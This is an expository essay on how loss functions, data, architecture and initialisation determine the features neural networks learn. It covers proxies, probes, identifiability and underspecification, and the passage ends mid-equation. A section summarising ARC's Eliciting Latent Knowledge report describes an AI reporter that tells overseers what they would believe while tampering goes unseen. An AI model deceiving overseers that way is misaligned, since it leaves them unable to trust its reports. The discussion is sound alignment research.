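# How the training objective shapes the concepts a neural network forms

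## What it means for an objective to give a network a concept

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A photograph or a sentence enters as a list of numbers, passes through a series of layers that multiply, add and apply a simple non-linear step, and leaves as a prediction. Training is the search for weights that make the predictions good. The training objective measures how good they are as a single number, either a loss, which training lowers, or a reward, which training raises. Engineers choose the objective but not what the layers in between will compute, so any concept the network learns, such as what a dog is or what a true answer is, is a by-product of the search.

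### How a loss or a reward changes the weights

Suppose a network receives a photograph of a husky and assigns a probability to each of a hundred breeds. A common loss is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct breed. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Gradient descent works out, for every weight $w$, how much the loss $L$ would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

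$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. Training repeats this update over many small batches of examples. The steps strengthen any internal computation that helps lower the loss, and nothing in the rule preserves a computation that doesn't affect the loss.

The choice of loss also determines what the best possible prediction is. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) explains that the best guess is the average outcome under squared error, and the most probable label when the loss counts mistakes. Whoever chooses the loss also has to decide whether mistaking a leopard for a cheetah is a smaller error than mistaking it for an elephant, since simply counting mistakes treats the two as equal.

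With a reward, unlike a loss of this kind, the input doesn't come with a correct answer. The network produces an output, something scores it (for example, a person, another network, or a program that runs tests on code), and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score doesn't indicate what a better output would be.

Nobody writes a network's internal computations by hand, because nobody has a workable rule for getting from pixels to "husky", and large networks have billions of weights to set. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying network internals, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

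### Representations, features, intended concepts and proxies

For each input, every layer of the network produces a vector, often of thousands of numbers, called the layer's representation of the input. A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors, or a component of them, that tracks some property of the input or of the upcoming output. If $h$ is the representation and $\phi$ the direction, the dot product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present. A feature does not have to correspond to a single neuron (one of the numbers in the vector), because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

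Researchers have used the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things they call features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points to a deeper ambiguity between the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in the network, and its content, such as "husky". Some definitions are stricter than the one above. Barez and colleagues count a structure as a feature only if it is causally relevant to the concept's expression as well as predictive of it.

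The intended concept is the property the designers want the network to track, such as a dog's breed or whether an answer is true. A proxy is a different property that correlates with the intended concept in the training data, so a network can earn a similar score by using it instead. In the textbook example, most of the huskies in a set of training images stand in snow and the wolves do not, so a network can tell the two animals apart by the background.

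A proxy can be much closer to the concept than that. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider how to look for a representation of truth in a large language model (LLM). A usable test set has to consist of settled, unambiguous claims, and among such claims "true" picks out the same ones as "true and easily verifiable online" and "accepted by the scientific community". Even perfect accuracy on that test set would not show which of the three properties the model represents.

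Some features are neither the intended concept nor an accident of the dataset. Freiesleben's example is the texture typical of sweaters. It reliably predicts sweaters in ordinary photographs, but people do not go by it, perhaps because other cues are easier to see from a distance. So a network can do well, even on new photographs, by using properties for which people have no everyday word.

### The same dog photographs under three losses

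We can train a network three times on the same dog photographs, starting from the same weights and changing only the loss.

The first loss is the negative log-probability of the correct breed label. To lower it, the network's representation must separate huskies from malamutes and both from beagles, and it doesn't have to preserve anything else. A husky asleep on a sofa and another running along a beach could have exactly the same vector without raising the loss, so the representation can discard pose, place and lighting. But the loss does not specify which evidence of breed to use. The best predictor depends on the probability of the label given all the pixels, and where the dog is small or blurred, the snow around it makes "husky" more probable. Reliance on snow can therefore be part of the optimum for that collection and does not necessarily mean that training stopped too early.

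Matching two crops of one photograph needs no labels. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, set out the standard recipe. Training draws a batch of $N$ photographs, cuts two random crops from each, and randomly recolours and blurs them. The network turns each crop into a representation, and a small extra network turns that into a vector $z$. For a crop $i$ whose partner is $j$, the loss is

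$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near matches from far ones, and the sum runs over all the other crops in the batch. With 4,096 photographs, each crop has one partner among 8,191 candidates. A loss of this kind, which pulls matched inputs together and pushes unmatched ones apart, is a contrastive objective. Once training ends, the extra network goes and the representation before it stays.

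The network can lower this loss by representing whatever the two crops share and other photographs lack. Representing the dog's breed helps somewhat, but if the batch contains photographs of two different huskies, the loss still pushes them apart, so it also helps to represent the tartan blanket under one of them. The network can drop whatever varies between two crops of one picture, such as the dog's size and position in the frame.

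Crops of a single photograph tend to share a colour distribution. Chen and colleagues recolour the crops because they conjecture that a network could otherwise use this similarity to match them without representing much else. But recolouring also gives the network no reason to represent coat colour, which a dog breeder might want it to keep. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) describes such alterations as a way to encode domain knowledge, since the person who chooses them specifies which changes don't affect an image's meaning.

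The last loss has the network fill in missing pixels. This is a generative objective, meaning a loss for predicting or reconstructing the data itself. In the version by He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, training divides each photograph into patches, typically 196 of them, and hides three quarters at random. An encoder processes the 49 visible patches, a smaller decoder predicts the pixel values of the rest, and the loss is the mean squared error over the hidden patches only:

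$$L = \frac{1}{n\,|M|} \sum_{p \in M} \lVert x_p - \hat{x}_p \rVert^2$$

with $M$ the set of hidden patches, $n$ the number of pixel values in a patch, $x_p$ the vector of a patch's true pixel values and $\hat{x}_p$ the vector of predicted ones. Lowering it takes information about shape, surface and light: where the rest of a half-visible ear must run, how the shadow falls across the grass. Breed matters just in so far as it changes pixels. That a dog is a husky helps to predict the pale markings on its face, but the lawn may cover more patches than the dog does, and squared error weighs a lawn pixel exactly as it weighs a dog pixel. The network can ignore names altogether. It can also ignore detail that the visible patches do not determine, like the lie of individual hairs, because under squared error the best guess there is an average.

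This objective includes a choice of how much of the picture to hide. Kaiming He and colleagues note that if only a few patches are missing, the network can fill them in by extending lines and textures from neighbouring patches, with little representation of parts or whole objects.

How useful it is for a network to represent snow therefore depends on the training objective. A network that names breeds benefits to the extent that snow correlates with breed. A network that matches crops benefits if both crops show snow and many other photographs don't. A network that fills in pixels benefits because snow covers patches of the image, whether or not it is related to dogs. Even when a concept is useful for an objective, a given network may not form it, because several concepts can fit the same loss.

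### Readable, used, and extending to new cases

Saying that the network trained on crops "has the concept" of breed could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

It could mean that some procedure can read the breed off the representation $h$. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes this precise with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is defined as $I(h, z) = H(h) - H(h \mid z)$, where $z$ is now the property and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Any value above zero counts, which is a very low bar. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it, but no one uses that information to navigate. The raw photograph already contains all the information about the dog's breed that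 the network will ever get from it, so how easily a property can be read off is usually more interesting than whether it can be.

A stronger claim is that the network uses the property. Besides the information condition, Yetman requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and that the state plays a role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Under Freiesleben's similar criterion, a part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active on instances of the concept and if removing or altering it removes or alters the concept's effect on the prediction. By this stronger standard, the map represents the streets but not the ink.

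Even a feature that the network uses may not extend to new cases as the human concept does. A person who knows what a husky is will recognise one on a beach and will not mistake a wolf in snow for one. A snow feature fails in both cases, even though it is readable and used. These cases are conflict inputs, test cases on which the intended concept and a proxy call for different outputs. A feature can also extend to some new cases and not others. Freiesleben compares this to a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones, and it would be odd to insist that she either has the concept of addition or lacks it. Herrmann and Levinstein include a similar idea in their standards for belief in language models. Their standards are accuracy, coherence, use and uniformity, which means that the same method of reading off truth should work for the locations of cities and for the sizes of numbers.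 A method that works only for numbers has picked out something narrower than truth.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's representation. Researchers freeze the network, collect its representations of labelled photographs, and fit a simple rule, usually linear, that predicts the breed from $h$. If the rule works on photographs it was not fitted to, breed is readable. The probe should be simple because a flexible one may compute the property itself from partial information in the representation. Researchers often check how well the same kind of probe does on randomly assigned labels. A good result shows that the information is available but not whether the network uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls well established.

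Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require someone to name the property in advance. It rewrites each representation as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions and $z$ now lists how active each feature is. Training lowers $\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. The first term keeps the reconstruction faithful, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, which is a hypothesis about what the feature represents. Because an SAE is also a trained network with its own objective, the features it yields depend on that objective as well as on the network under study.

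In steering, researchers change a network's representation and observe the effect on its output. They take a direction $v$, such as the average representation of husky photographs minus the average for beagles, and add a multiple of it to the representation $h$ during a run, giving $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the network now labels a photograph of a beagle "husky", that is evidence that the direction influences the answer, which a probe alone cannot provide. The added vector may shift several features at once, so the result does not prove that the network has a distinct "husky" feature. And if every husky photograph used to compute $v$ had snow in it, $v$ may represent snow and still change the answer to "husky".

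### The stages of training

Many networks are trained on several objectives in turn. A language model usually starts with pretraining, which raises the probability it gives to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. After "New Orleans is in", for example, the weights shift so that "Louisiana" becomes more probable. Pretraining uses enormous amounts of text and no labels. Supervised fine-tuning follows, on a much smaller set of example requests paired with the answers a developer wants. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model generates answers and training raises their reward. A program can often check answers in code and mathematics, but not helpfulness or tone, so for those developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and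 the language model is trained to raise the reward model's score. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as a way to extend human checking to many more answers than people could check themselves.

Image networks go through stages too. After filling in pixels, a network can lose its decoder and train further on naming breeds.

Each training stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced. A feature found after RLHF may therefore have formed during pretraining, and someone who examines only the finished model can't tell which stage it came from.

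### What else shapes the features

The objective, the data, the architecture (how the layers connect) and the starting weights all shape the features a network forms. If the huskies had been photographed in summer, snow would not have been a proxy for them, even with the same loss. A convolutional network, whose early connections join only neighbouring parts of the image, learns some patterns more easily than a network without that restriction. Starting weights can come from a random draw or from earlier training. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) treats them as a source of bias separate from architecture, and compares both kinds of start across several architectures on the same small concept-learning tasks.

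So showing that the objective produced a feature requires holding the other three fixed, which comparisons between off-the-shelf models rarely do. *MOSAIC* (2026) compares networks for reading pathology slides, but on one of its datasets the only model trained on labels was also the only purely convolutional one, so anything peculiar to that model could come from either the labels or the architecture. Other studies have cleaner designs. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) uses the same encoder architecture for every objective. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) draws on 25 networks with the same architecture and training data, each trained on a different visual task. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) keeps the images fixed and changes only their labels.

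That last design also shows that separating the objective from the data takes some care. The labels are part of the dataset, but changing them changes the loss that training minimizes, as does changing the crops or the number of hidden patches. Supervised fine-tuning of language models, by contrast, commonly keeps the next-token loss of pretraining and changes the text, so an effect attributed to a new training stage may come from new data under the old objective.

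## What a training loss decides and what it leaves open

If two networks have the same loss on every training example, the loss doesn't favour either one, however different they are inside. So a designer who wants a network to form a particular concept should first work out which other networks would have the same loss as the intended one.

Networks with the same training loss may hold the same information in different coordinates, as two surveyors can map one city on differently angled grids. They may also track different properties that agree on every training example. Different coordinates mostly make a network harder to inspect, but tracking a different property causes problems for everyone who relies on the network.

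### The same predictions in different coordinates

Many networks end in the same way. The last layer takes the representation $f(x)$, a vector of $M$ numbers, multiplies it by a vector $g(y)$ for each possible answer $y$, and turns the dot products into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))}$$

In a network that names dog breeds, $y$ is a breed and $g(y)$ holds the last layer's weights for that breed. In a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) shows that some contrastive objectives also have this form, with pieces of images as the possible answers.

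The probabilities depend on $f$ and $g$ only through their dot product. Take any invertible matrix $A$, replace $f$ by $Af$, and replace every $g$ by $A^{-\top} g$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. The matrices cancel:

$$(Af)^\top (A^{-\top} g) = f^\top A^\top A^{-\top} g = f^\top g$$

For example, $f = (1, 2)$ and $g = (3, 1)$ have the dot product $3 + 2 = 5$. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

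Then $Af = (2, 3)$ and $A^{-\top} g = (1, 1)$, and their dot product is again $2 + 3 = 5$. The dot product is unchanged for every input and every answer, so the loss is the same on any dataset.

Roeder and colleagues prove the converse, which is more surprising: under a condition on the answers, a linear change like this is the only freedom there is. Suppose two models, $(f, g)$ and $(f', g')$, give the same probabilities for every input. Pick two answers, $a$ and $b$, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

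$$(g'(a) - g'(b))^\top f'(x) = (g(a) - g(b))^\top f(x)$$

Now pick $M$ such pairs of answers. Make the differences $g'(a) - g'(b)$ the columns of a matrix $L'$, and the differences $g(a) - g(b)$ the columns of $L$. The $M$ equations become $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

$$f'(x) = L'^{-\top} L^\top f(x) = A f(x)$$

The matrix $A$ depends only on the answer vectors, so it is the same for every input. Any two models that fit the same distribution have representations related by an invertible linear map, a property called linear identifiability.

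The condition, which Roeder and colleagues call diversity, is that the difference vectors of some $M$ pairs of answers are linearly independent. This requires at least $M + 1$ answers. Language models meet this condition easily. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 chooses among roughly 50,000 tokens, far more than the length of its representation.

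A network that names a hundred breeds may not meet this condition, because a hundred labels give at most 99 independent differences. If the representation has 512 numbers, at least 413 dimensions are left in which the network could store anything, such as the time of day or the colour of the sofa, without changing the probabilities it gives. A loss with few labels therefore leaves open much more than the choice of coordinates.

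### What this means for probes, neurons and similarity scores

Suppose a linear probe with weights $a$ reads a property from the representation as $a^\top f$. On the changed representation $Af$, a probe with weights $A^{-\top} a$ gives the same reading for every input, by the same cancellation as before. So if breed is linearly readable in one of two equivalent networks, it is linearly readable in the other. But a probe fitted to one network and applied unchanged to the other may give meaningless readings. In practice, even probes fitted separately to each network can score slightly differently, because people often penalize large weights when fitting probes, and the size of the weights needed for a given reading depends on the coordinates.

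The consequences are worse for single neurons. Suppose the first number in $f$ tracks snow and the second tracks pointed ears. In the example above, the second number in $Af$ is the sum of the two, so one neuron responds to both properties. The loss is the same either way, so if researchers find that a neuron in this layer tracks just one property, something else must explain it, such as the architecture or a penalty on the size of the weights.

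Cosine similarity, the usual measure of whether two inputs are alike to a network, can also change while the network's predictions stay the same. The vectors $(1, 2)$ and $(2, -1)$ are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying them by $A$ gives $(2, 3)$ and $(4, 1)$, whose similarity is 0.74, without changing any prediction. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) makes the general point that rotations and reflections preserve the geometry of such vectors but other invertible maps need not. The contrastive loss for matching crops of photographs is an exception because it includes cosine similarity, so a linear change that distorted the angles between the vectors it compares would generally change the loss.

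### How closely trained networks follow the theorem

The theorem assumes two models with identical probabilities, which separate training runs never produce. Roeder and colleagues therefore measured how close to linear the relation is between separately trained networks. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that best align two sets of vectors and measures how strongly the mapped vectors correlate. With a contrastive objective on small photographs, the correlation rose during training and was higher with more data and with larger networks. In four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers matched each other better than earlier layers did, which fits the theory because it covers only the last layer.

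Nielsen and colleagues show that two models can make nearly the same predictions with very different representations. Suppose every label vector is long and every photograph's representation points closest to its own label's vector. The correct label then gets almost all the probability, and the order of the wrong labels hardly affects the predictions. Rearranging the clusters of photographs, and moving each label vector along with its cluster, therefore changes the predictions very little. In one such construction, the two models' probabilities differed by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions) of 0.0001, yet the mean correlation between their representations was about 0.001.

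They found something similar in networks they trained on photographs in ten classes. Two runs ended with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. In one, the cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other it lay between the automobiles and the horses. The correlation was 0.55. Each network represented an image with only two numbers, which forces the clusters into a ring, so the effect may well be smaller with representations of ordinary size. In separate tests on synthetic data, wider networks ended up more alike. Still, a similar loss is not enough evidence that two networks have similar representations, even up to a linear map.

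### Latent prediction leaves more open

Latent prediction has a matching symmetry. Here a network predicts the representation of one part of the data from the representation of another and never has to produce the data itself. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) does this with an encoder $f$ and a predictor $q$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social-JEPA*, use the loss

$$L = \lVert q(f(x_c)) - f(x_t) \rVert^2$$

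where $x_c$ is the visible context and $x_t$ is the target. Replace $f$ by $Af$, and replace $q$ by a predictor that undoes $A$, predicts as before, and applies $A$ again: $\tilde q(z) = A\,q(A^{-1} z)$. The prediction and the target are now both multiplied by $A$, and so is the error between them. If the error was zero, it stays zero.

Rotating the representations leaves the size of a nonzero error unchanged, but other matrices can change it. Shrinking every representation to a tenth of its length cuts the loss to a hundredth of its value without helping the network predict anything better. At the limit of this shrinking, the encoder produces the same vector for every input and the loss is zero. These methods therefore need an additional rule to prevent this collapse.

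The predictor can also be nonlinear, and this matters more for concepts. *SJEPA* (2026) proves that if an encoder and predictor fit the data exactly, one can apply any one-to-one function to the representation and adjust the predictor to match, without losing the exact fit. A linear probe may therefore be able to read a property in one network but not in another that predicts equally well. Models of the form $\exp(f^\top g)$ don't have this problem as long as they meet the diversity condition.

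Extra constraints can restore a linear relation between the representation and the true variables behind the data. LeJEPA, a variant of JEPA, adds a term that pushes the representations toward a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that if the true variables are Gaussian too, the best representation is a rotation or reflection of them. This is because, among all recodings with the required spread, linear ones preserve the most correlation between an input and its partner, so any nonlinear recoding has a higher loss. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) gets a similar result, up to a linear map and a shift, by assuming that the prediction errors are Gaussian.

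LeJEPA's guarantee of linear recovery depends heavily on these assumptions. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) notes that, for variables in ordinary flat space, the guarantee holds only if they are Gaussian. The direction from which a camera views an object lies on a sphere, and the angles of a two-jointed arm lie on a ring-shaped surface, so neither qualifies. Even in the ideal case, LeJEPA recovers the variables only up to a rotation, which mixes them across neurons. *DSReg* (2026) therefore treats recovering each variable separately, up to order and sign, as a stronger goal that needs more than LeJEPA provides.

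Zhang and colleagues trained JEPA models separately on different views of the same toy objects, then fitted a linear map from one representation to the other. On held-out pairs the map explained 89 percent of the variance, where exact linear equivalence would give 100 percent. The figure was still 62 percent when they scrambled all the pixels, so much of the match doesn't depend on the models having represented objects. In a comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the map explained only 49 percent.

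### What concept-labelled data can fix

A designer can remove some of this freedom with more data. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) assume that each observation is an unknown, possibly very nonlinear function of a hidden vector $Z$. They define a simple concept as a direction $a$ in the space of $Z$, with the value $a^\top Z$. For a photograph, this value might be how red the object is. The designer has one ordinary dataset and several filtered ones, each selected (perhaps noisily) for particular values of one or more concepts, such as dark red objects.

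They show that $n + 2$ datasets, the ordinary one and $n + 1$ filtered ones, are typically enough to identify $n$ concepts. The number doesn't depend on how many hidden variables there are. With 1,000 hidden variables and five concepts of interest, seven datasets would be enough, while recovering all the variables, as in earlier theory, would take about 1,000. The filters must differ enough that, for any two concepts, each has a dataset that selects for it and not for the other.

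Any two models that fit all these datasets then give each concept the same value on every input, apart from a scale, a shift and the order of the concepts. A mixture of snow and ears can no longer be one of those concepts. The direction $a$ is still not determined, because $a^\top Z = (Ta)^\top (T^{-\top} Z)$ for any invertible $T$. The data also don't constrain any concept that no filter selected for.

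Rajendran and colleagues tried this on small, clean synthetic problems with two to four concepts among three to eight hidden variables. The learned values explained between 94 and 99 percent of the variance in the true ones. They also ran an experiment on a language model, but they assumed from the start that the model represents truth linearly, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem.

The theorem also assumes that $Z$ has a probability density, which rules out two concepts that always occur together. If every husky in a collection stands in snow and nothing else does, then selecting for huskies also selects for snow, and no number of such datasets will separate the two.

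### Different concepts that fit the same data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on fresh data from the same source. They distinguish this from cases where achieving a low loss conflicts with what the designers want. In one such case they cite, a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflects a doctor's judgment, which may draw on information missing from the photograph, so the lowest possible loss requires using it. When a procedure is underspecified, a model that uses the intended concept would do just as well as the others, but training may return one that doesn't use it.

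The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a model of an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow exponentially at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 with four infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.25 a day, and so does a rate of 0.35 with ten days. But in the standard equations, about 15 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 36 percent in the second. With the parameter values that D'Amour and colleagues plotted, the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. The forecast depended on the starting value of $D$ used in the fitting.

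People eventually learn which model of an epidemic was right, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a case in which they might never find out.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its main part is a predictor, a network that predicts what the camera will show next from the video so far and a proposed series of actions. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the video alone. But the video can also look good when a plan ends with a thief taking the diamond and a fake picture in front of the camera.

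To predict that video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering internally. So ARC considers adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they know the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in hard ones.

At least two different reporters would do well in this training. One, the direct translator, finds the predictor's representation of where the diamond is and puts it into words. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the room. The other, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe, and answers with that.

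| Case | Can people label it? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera intact | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Theft in plain view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| Theft behind a tampered camera | No | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the first two rows can be in the training data. The reporters give the same answers on those rows, so they have the same loss. If people sometimes mislabel a case, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces their mistakes.

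This is harder to fix than a snowy background. Researchers can photograph a husky on a beach, but in the vault the conflict inputs are exactly the cases that people get wrong. ARC considers ways to label more of them, such as having someone plan the tampering and then label the resulting video, knowing what really happened. That defeats a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a very careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. The second reporter would still miss a trick that relies on physics no person understands.

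### Penalties that might favour the honest reporter

If designers can't tell the two reporters apart by their answers, they may be able to do so by how the reporters work internally. They can add a penalty to the loss for some property that the human simulator is expected to have and the direct translator is not. ARC considers a series of such penalties and looks for a conceivable case in which each one fails.

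Penalizing complexity might favor the translator over the human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the translator only has to locate a few facts in the predictor. But the predictor can grow while the human model stays the same size. If the predictor represents the vault as atoms or fields, translating that into "diamond" or "person" may be complicated, and at some point the simulator becomes simpler than the translator.

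Penalizing computation time looks better, because the simulator must reason through the human model to answer a question, while the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. ARC's counterexample is that the training questions may not require much reasoning. If simulating a person's conclusion takes a modest, fixed amount of computation and the translator must search through the predictor's $10^{13}$ internal variables, the simulator can still be faster. Christiano and colleagues consider this one of their weaker counterexamples, since well-chosen difficult training questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

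People could also compare the reporter's answers across inputs, such as two nearly identical break-ins where the tampering is obvious in one and slightly too subtle to see in the other. A reporter that answers "no diamond" for the first and "diamond" for the second is suspicious. But training against such comparisons could produce a reporter that computes which answers would look consistent to the people checking, and the amount of computation this takes depends on those people, not on the size of the predictor. Here too, ARC calls its argument far from watertight.

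In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest for further ideas and received 197 proposals. *ELK prize results* describes one winning proposal, which was to penalize reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt. The diamond's fate changes little from one attempt to the next, but the human simulator's answer flips abruptly when the screen becomes too quick to see. The counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in something like sentences, where a tiny change inside the network, such as inserting a "not", can mean a huge change in the world it describes. An honest reporter's answers would then jump too, and it would also be penalized.

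All of these counterexamples show that training could produce the human simulator, but not how often it would. It isn't obvious to Christiano and colleagues which reporter gradient descent would find. They think it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions leads to honest answers on hard ones, since the predictor already represents what happened. They report that many people who are optimistic about AI alignment expect something like this, or expect weaker systems to help solve the problem before it becomes serious.

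ARC looks for a method that works in the worst case because one that happens to work now might fail soon after AI systems surpass people, perhaps without much warning. That is a good reason to want a guarantee, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces human simulators. The argument does show that a low loss on questions people can answer gives no assurance about the answers to questions they can't, and that which reporter forms depends on things other than the loss.

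### What settles a tie

A model with two weights can show how training chooses between solutions with the same loss. The model takes two numbers for each photograph, $x_1$ for husky-shaped ears and $x_2$ for snow. Every husky in the training set is $(1, 3)$ and every wolf is $(0, 0)$. The model's output is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, which should be 1 for a husky and 0 for a wolf, and the loss is the squared error. Any weights with $w_1 + 3 w_2 = 1$ have a loss of zero, including $(1, 0)$, which uses only the ears, and $(0, \tfrac{1}{3})$, which uses only the snow.

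If training starts from $(0, 0)$, every gradient step is a multiple of $(1, 3)$, so the weight on snow grows three times as fast as the weight on ears. Training ends at $(0.1, 0.3)$, where snow supplies nine tenths of the output. A husky on a beach, $(1, 0)$, scores only 0.1. D'Amour and colleagues use the more general result that, for models linear in the trained weights, gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

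The network comes to rely on snow here because a small change in snow's weight reduces the error a lot. As that weight grows, the error shrinks, and so does the gradient that would have increased the weight on ears. Learning stops once the error is zero, so a network that has learned a proxy that works perfectly on its training data may never form the intended concept.

Starting weights can reverse the outcome. If training starts from $(1, 0)$, the loss is already zero, so training changes nothing and the husky on the beach gets a score of 1. Fine-tuning a pretrained network is similar, because the features it already has are the easiest to use. In the vault example, the predictor already represents what happened to the diamond, which helps the direct translator. But if it learned from a lot of human writing, it may also represent what people would say about the video, which helps the human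 simulator.

Architecture matters because it affects how strongly each property is represented in the inputs to later layers. Suppose an earlier layer had divided the snow signal by three, so that huskies were $(1, 1)$. Training from zero would then end at $(0.5, 0.5)$, with snow and ears contributing equally. This change of coordinates doesn't affect which solutions are available or their loss, but it changes which one training reaches. It can therefore help determine whether the network learns the intended concept or a proxy.

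Deep networks don't follow a rule this simple, but D'Amour and colleagues found the same kind of dependence on arbitrary choices in real applications. In one study, they predicted people's eye pressure from genetic variants. Many of these variants are so closely correlated that it is hard to tell from the training data which ones affect eye pressure. They built 1,000 predictors, each using a different selection of variants from the same correlated groups. All did about equally well on British test subjects. Their accuracy varied much more on people with other backgrounds, and a predictor's accuracy on the British group was little guide to its accuracy on the rest (a rank correlation of 0.135).

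Researchers retrained large networks for photographs, medical images, text and health records, changing only details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Fifty copies of one image network were all about 75.9 percent accurate, with a spread of roughly a tenth of a percentage point. In every area, networks that scored about the same on ordinary test data differed on tests designed to examine particular behaviours.

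Designers can retrain with several seeds as an easy check. If the networks disagree on conflict inputs, the loss and the data do not determine which concept forms. Agreement is less informative, because all the runs may rely on the same proxy. In the two-weight model, any start close to zero ends close to $(0.1, 0.3)$, so a hundred seeds could agree almost perfectly even though nearly all of the output comes from the snow.

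## Choosing an objective for images: contrastive, reconstruction and latent prediction

The two-weight model relied more on snow than on ears because the snow values were three times as large. Some training objectives favour large signals in this way, while others favour signals that stay the same when the picture changes. The difference matters most when the photographs have no labels, because the loss then doesn't specify the intended concept.

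### What each loss rewards

The contrastive loss for matching two altered copies, or views, of a photograph goes by the name InfoNCE. Since it is the logarithm of a fraction, it splits into two terms:

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)}{\tau} + \log \sum_{k \neq i} \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)}{\tau}\right)$$

*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) explains that the first term of the contrastive loss rewards bringing the two views of a photograph together, and the second governs how the network spreads out all the views in the batch. Encoding a feature that the two views share and other photographs lack therefore lowers the loss, no matter how few pixels the feature occupies.

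Masked reconstruction favors features that explain more of the variation in the hidden pixels, because they lower the squared error more. The simplest relative of this method is a linear network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Esser and colleagues note that this network's representation is closely related to principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

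Latent prediction replaces the hidden pixels with their representation. For I-JEPA, the standard version for images, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, give a loss of the form

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert q(f(x_c)) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar f(x_t)) \rVert^2$$

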